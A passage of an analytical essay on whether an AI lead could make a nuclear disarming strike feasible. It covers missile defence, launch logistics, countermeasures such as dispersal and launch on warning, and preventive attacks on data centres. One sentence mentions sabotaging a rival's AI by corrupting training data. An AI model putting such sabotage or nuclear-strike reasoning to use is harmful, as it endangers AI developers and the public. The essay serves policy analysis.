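In the hypothetical case, the rival would have to keep this up for four and a half years, from when the changes take effect until the hardware arrives. Few navies could keep every available boat at sea for that long. Second crews would help, but training one for a nuclear submarine probably takes years. Launchers also need repair, and their crews need rest. If each launcher could spend a third of its time dispersed, a state with 90 launchers could keep 30 hidden at a time, and it would need 270 to keep 90 hidden.

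Accidents would also add up. If 100 launchers each drove 50 kilometres a day and had one serious accident for every million kilometres, they would have about eight in four and a half years. A modern warhead is very unlikely to explode in a crash, but a fire could scatter plutonium. Winter-Levy worries about other quick fixes. A state that fears interception might send its crews fewer radio signals, and one that fears losing contact with them might let junior officers launch on their own authority. Either would make it easier for a misunderstanding to start a nuclear war.

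Launching on warning costs almost nothing extra for a state that already has early-warning radars or satellites, but it creates a risk of launching on a false alarm. If that risk were 1 per cent a year, it would reach 4.4 per cent over four and a half years. The policy would make sense only if the state thought it prevented a larger risk of attack. The disarming side could also leave too little time for it by firing from submarines close to the coast. Pimpale estimates that such missiles could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch.

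Adding warheads is easier to sustain, but it can conflict with dispersal, because a submarine has to return to port to load them. A state that already fears an imminent attack might do better to keep the submarine at sea with the warheads it already carries.

The political scientist James Fearon writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state facing a good missile defence could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country. He also relays a suggestion that missile submarines could patrol in lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, where enemy ships could not follow. But a lake is easier to barrage than an ocean. Based on Pimpale's figure for the reach of a one-megaton depth charge, about 780 charges would cover Baikal and about 100 would cover Qinghai, which is only some 30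 metres deep. The state would also need a shipyard on the shore. Smuggling weapons would be quicker, but if they were discovered, that could start the war they were meant to deter.

### The leader's advantages

Pimpale estimates that a state could go from a sufficient AI lead to a working disarming strike in two to five years. He allows three to five years for the missile defence, so the two-year figure holds only if the state starts building before its lead is large enough, or if its strike leaves almost nothing to intercept. He accepts that orbiting interceptors would be hard to disguise. If a rival saw them from the start of the build and needed five years for new hardware, the state would have two years in which to strike if the defence took three years to build, and none if it took five.

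Pimpale expects the leader to win mainly because it could overcome each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next. Suppose the two sides take turns, and neither starts work until the other has fielded something. If the leader needs b years to overcome a countermeasure and the rival needs a years to field another, the rival is vulnerable for this fraction of the time:

a / (a + b)

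If the rival needs five years to respond to each advance and the leader needs one year to overcome each response, the rival is exposed 83 per cent of the time. If the rival can respond in six months with operational changes, the figure is 33 per cent. A real rival could shorten its exposure by working on its next response while the current one still held. The leader's speed would also vary, since new software might identify decoys within weeks, but searching twice as much ocean would take more ships or drones.

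A secret build would delay the rival's response. Pimpale suggests that a state could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space, though this would violate the Outer Space Treaty. One spy could expose the plan, and a state that hides its advantage can use it only by attacking. If the state revealed its advantage, the rival might give in without a war but would also have time to respond.

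Winter-Levy points out that a state could improve its intelligence without building anything visible. AI could search the images and signals the state already collects, and the rival might never learn of it. This is probably the most likely way for a force to become vulnerable without its owner noticing. The danger would be greatest for a small force on low alert, which might depend on one hidden submarine while existing weapons could reach nearly everything else. But better software would not intercept any missiles that survived the strike.

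### What AI cannot hurry

Amdahl's law also limits how fast the disarming side can build. If a fraction w of a six-year programme consists of waiting for factories, rockets or tests, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the programme takes

6 × (w + (1 − w)/s) years

| Share of time spent waiting | Other work 5 times faster | Other work 10 times faster | Other work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
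| One-sixth | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| One-third | 2.8 years | 2.4 years | 2.0 years |
| One-half | 3.6 years | 3.3 years | 3.0 years |

Even if AI did all the other work instantly, a six-year programme could be cut to two years only if waiting took up no more than two of the original six. A state could reduce the waiting by running tests in parallel or building factories early, but building early would mean paying for factories before the design was finished.

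Launches alone could take years. If each satellite weighed 715 kilograms, as in Lair and colleagues' estimate, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would weigh about 71,500 tonnes. A rocket carrying 17 tonnes, roughly what SpaceX's reusable Falcon 9 can lift to low orbit, would need about 4,200 launches, or nearly six a day for two years. SpaceX launched the Falcon 9 fewer than 200 times in 2025. A rocket carrying 100 tonnes would still need to fly about once a day. The 7,800 interceptors in CBO's design would need only about 330 Falcon 9 launches, but they could engage just ten missiles at a time. Either constellation would be visible to telescopes and radar as it was deployed.

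Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. Sound travels differently through warm and cold water, so a navy that wants to track submarines all year has to test its sensors in every season. Fearon adds that a brilliant design still needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Armed forces then have to learn to use the result. Winter-Levy expects these institutional delays to outlast many of the technical ones, especially for an attack that requires rehearsing thousands of steps.

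The retaliating side's institutions are also slow. Its leaders may doubt the threat, argue over the budget or refuse to put nuclear weapons on public roads. Fearon thinks effective countermeasures exist, but says how quickly a state could adopt them would depend on its politics and organisation.

### How long an AI lead might last

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by seven months, which is much shorter than any plausible time for building a disarming force. The lead would have to grow to matter. If the leader's research ran s times as fast as the follower's for t years, the lead would grow by (s − 1) × t years, measured at the follower's pace. After two years, a seven-month lead would grow to about nine months if the leader's research were 1.1 times as fast, and to 2.6 years if it were twice as fast. The gap would therefore become large only if the leader's AI sped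 up its own development much more than the follower's AI did.

Current measurements do not settle whether the retaliating side could adapt in time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The tasks are mostly software work, and METR measures their length by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, a seven-month lead would let the leader's AI complete tasks about five times as long as the follower's. But completing longer tasks doesn't mean that research goes five times faster, and it is even weaker evidence about missiles or submarines.

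AI secrets have also spread quickly so far. Pimpale notes that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, soon had counterparts from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A lagging developer can also imitate a stronger model by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of trying this with its Claude models. Tighter security would slow leaks, but according to Pimpale, Anthropic says its own precautions slow its work.

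The follower could also sabotage the leader's AI by corrupting training data or interfering with a training run. Pimpale thinks combining several such methods might delay the leader by several months. That would be most of the current lead, but it would matter much less against a lead of several years.

Pimpale expects Russia to depend in the 2030s on open models several years behind the best, which would put it in a weaker position. The gap could be shorter if Chinese companies keep releasing strong open models or China chooses to help. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to build a more survivable force. China could use that time because it has its own AI industry, but Russia would need another country to supply one. The smaller nuclear states would be even easier to overtake.

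This argument is stronger over the long run than over the first few years. Even without advanced AI, Russia can send more submarines to sea, disperse its launchers or load more warheads onto its missiles. Those measures might be enough for two years, but not indefinitely against a rival whose industrial lead kept growing.

### How sure the disarming side must be

The same essay concludes that a large technological lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough for a state to risk it. In the essay's account, the remaining doubt would give China time to strengthen its forces, which would create more doubt and more time.

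Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike would depend on thousands of uncertain and untested steps. Some steps would have backups, so one failure need not ruin the strike, but a mistake in the planners' assumptions could affect all the steps together.

Suppose the planners' models give a disarming strike a 99 per cent chance of success, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival has a countermeasure the models omit, which would cut the chance of success to 20 per cent. The overall chance is then about 91 per cent. Better weapons that raised the models' figure to 99.9 per cent would raise the overall chance only to about 92 per cent. The disarming side would gain more from learning about the rival's countermeasures, which the rival has most reason to conceal.

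How certain a leader needs to be before attacking depends on the alternative. In peacetime the alternative is not attacking, and a 9 per cent chance of losing several cities would be a strong reason to choose it. In a crisis, a leader convinced that the rival was about to launch might accept much worse odds. Pimpale also thinks that authoritarian governments, or states already at war, might be more willing to absorb losses.

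Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would accept an attack and did not want another war. Political restraint can therefore protect a state even when its weapons don't, but no state can be sure that a future rival will be restrained.

### The temptation to act early

In the hypothetical case, the rival notices the build after one year. If the build takes six years, the rival has five years left in which it could negotiate, spy, build new weapons or wait for the project to fail. If the build takes two years, the rival has only one year left, in which it could change its operations and perhaps attack the project.

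Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Sabotage would have to come early, because destroying data centres would slow the training of new models but not remove satellites already in orbit. Pimpale also warns that the needed AI may already exist once the lead is large. Missile attacks on data centres could also cause a nuclear war by mistake. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, so early-warning crews might think the missiles were aimed at the government in nearby Washington.

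Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that uncertainty about a rival's progress can make an early strike seem rational. She favors shortening the uncertain period by developing AI quickly and letting rivals see enough of the progress to judge it. But this approach could also shorten the time a rival has to strengthen its nuclear forces, so it would help only if what the rival saw was reassuring.

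Pimpale suggests that a treaty could give both sides a reason to wait. The leader might place older missile designs or AI models in escrow. If it broke the agreement, the lagging side would receive them and could rebuild its deterrent faster. The arrangement would still have to work before the leader's strike was ready, and the leader might demand large concessions because it expected its position to improve.

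Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether fear of falling behind could lead to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most mental work. According to the abstract of a RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but an attack to preserve one state's monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent a monopoly. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND found the odds highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting gains from being first. If attacks to preserve a monopoly are the more likely kind, the lagging side may have to protect its data centres from the leader before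 its missiles, and its nuclear weapons would be one of the leader's main reasons to hold back.
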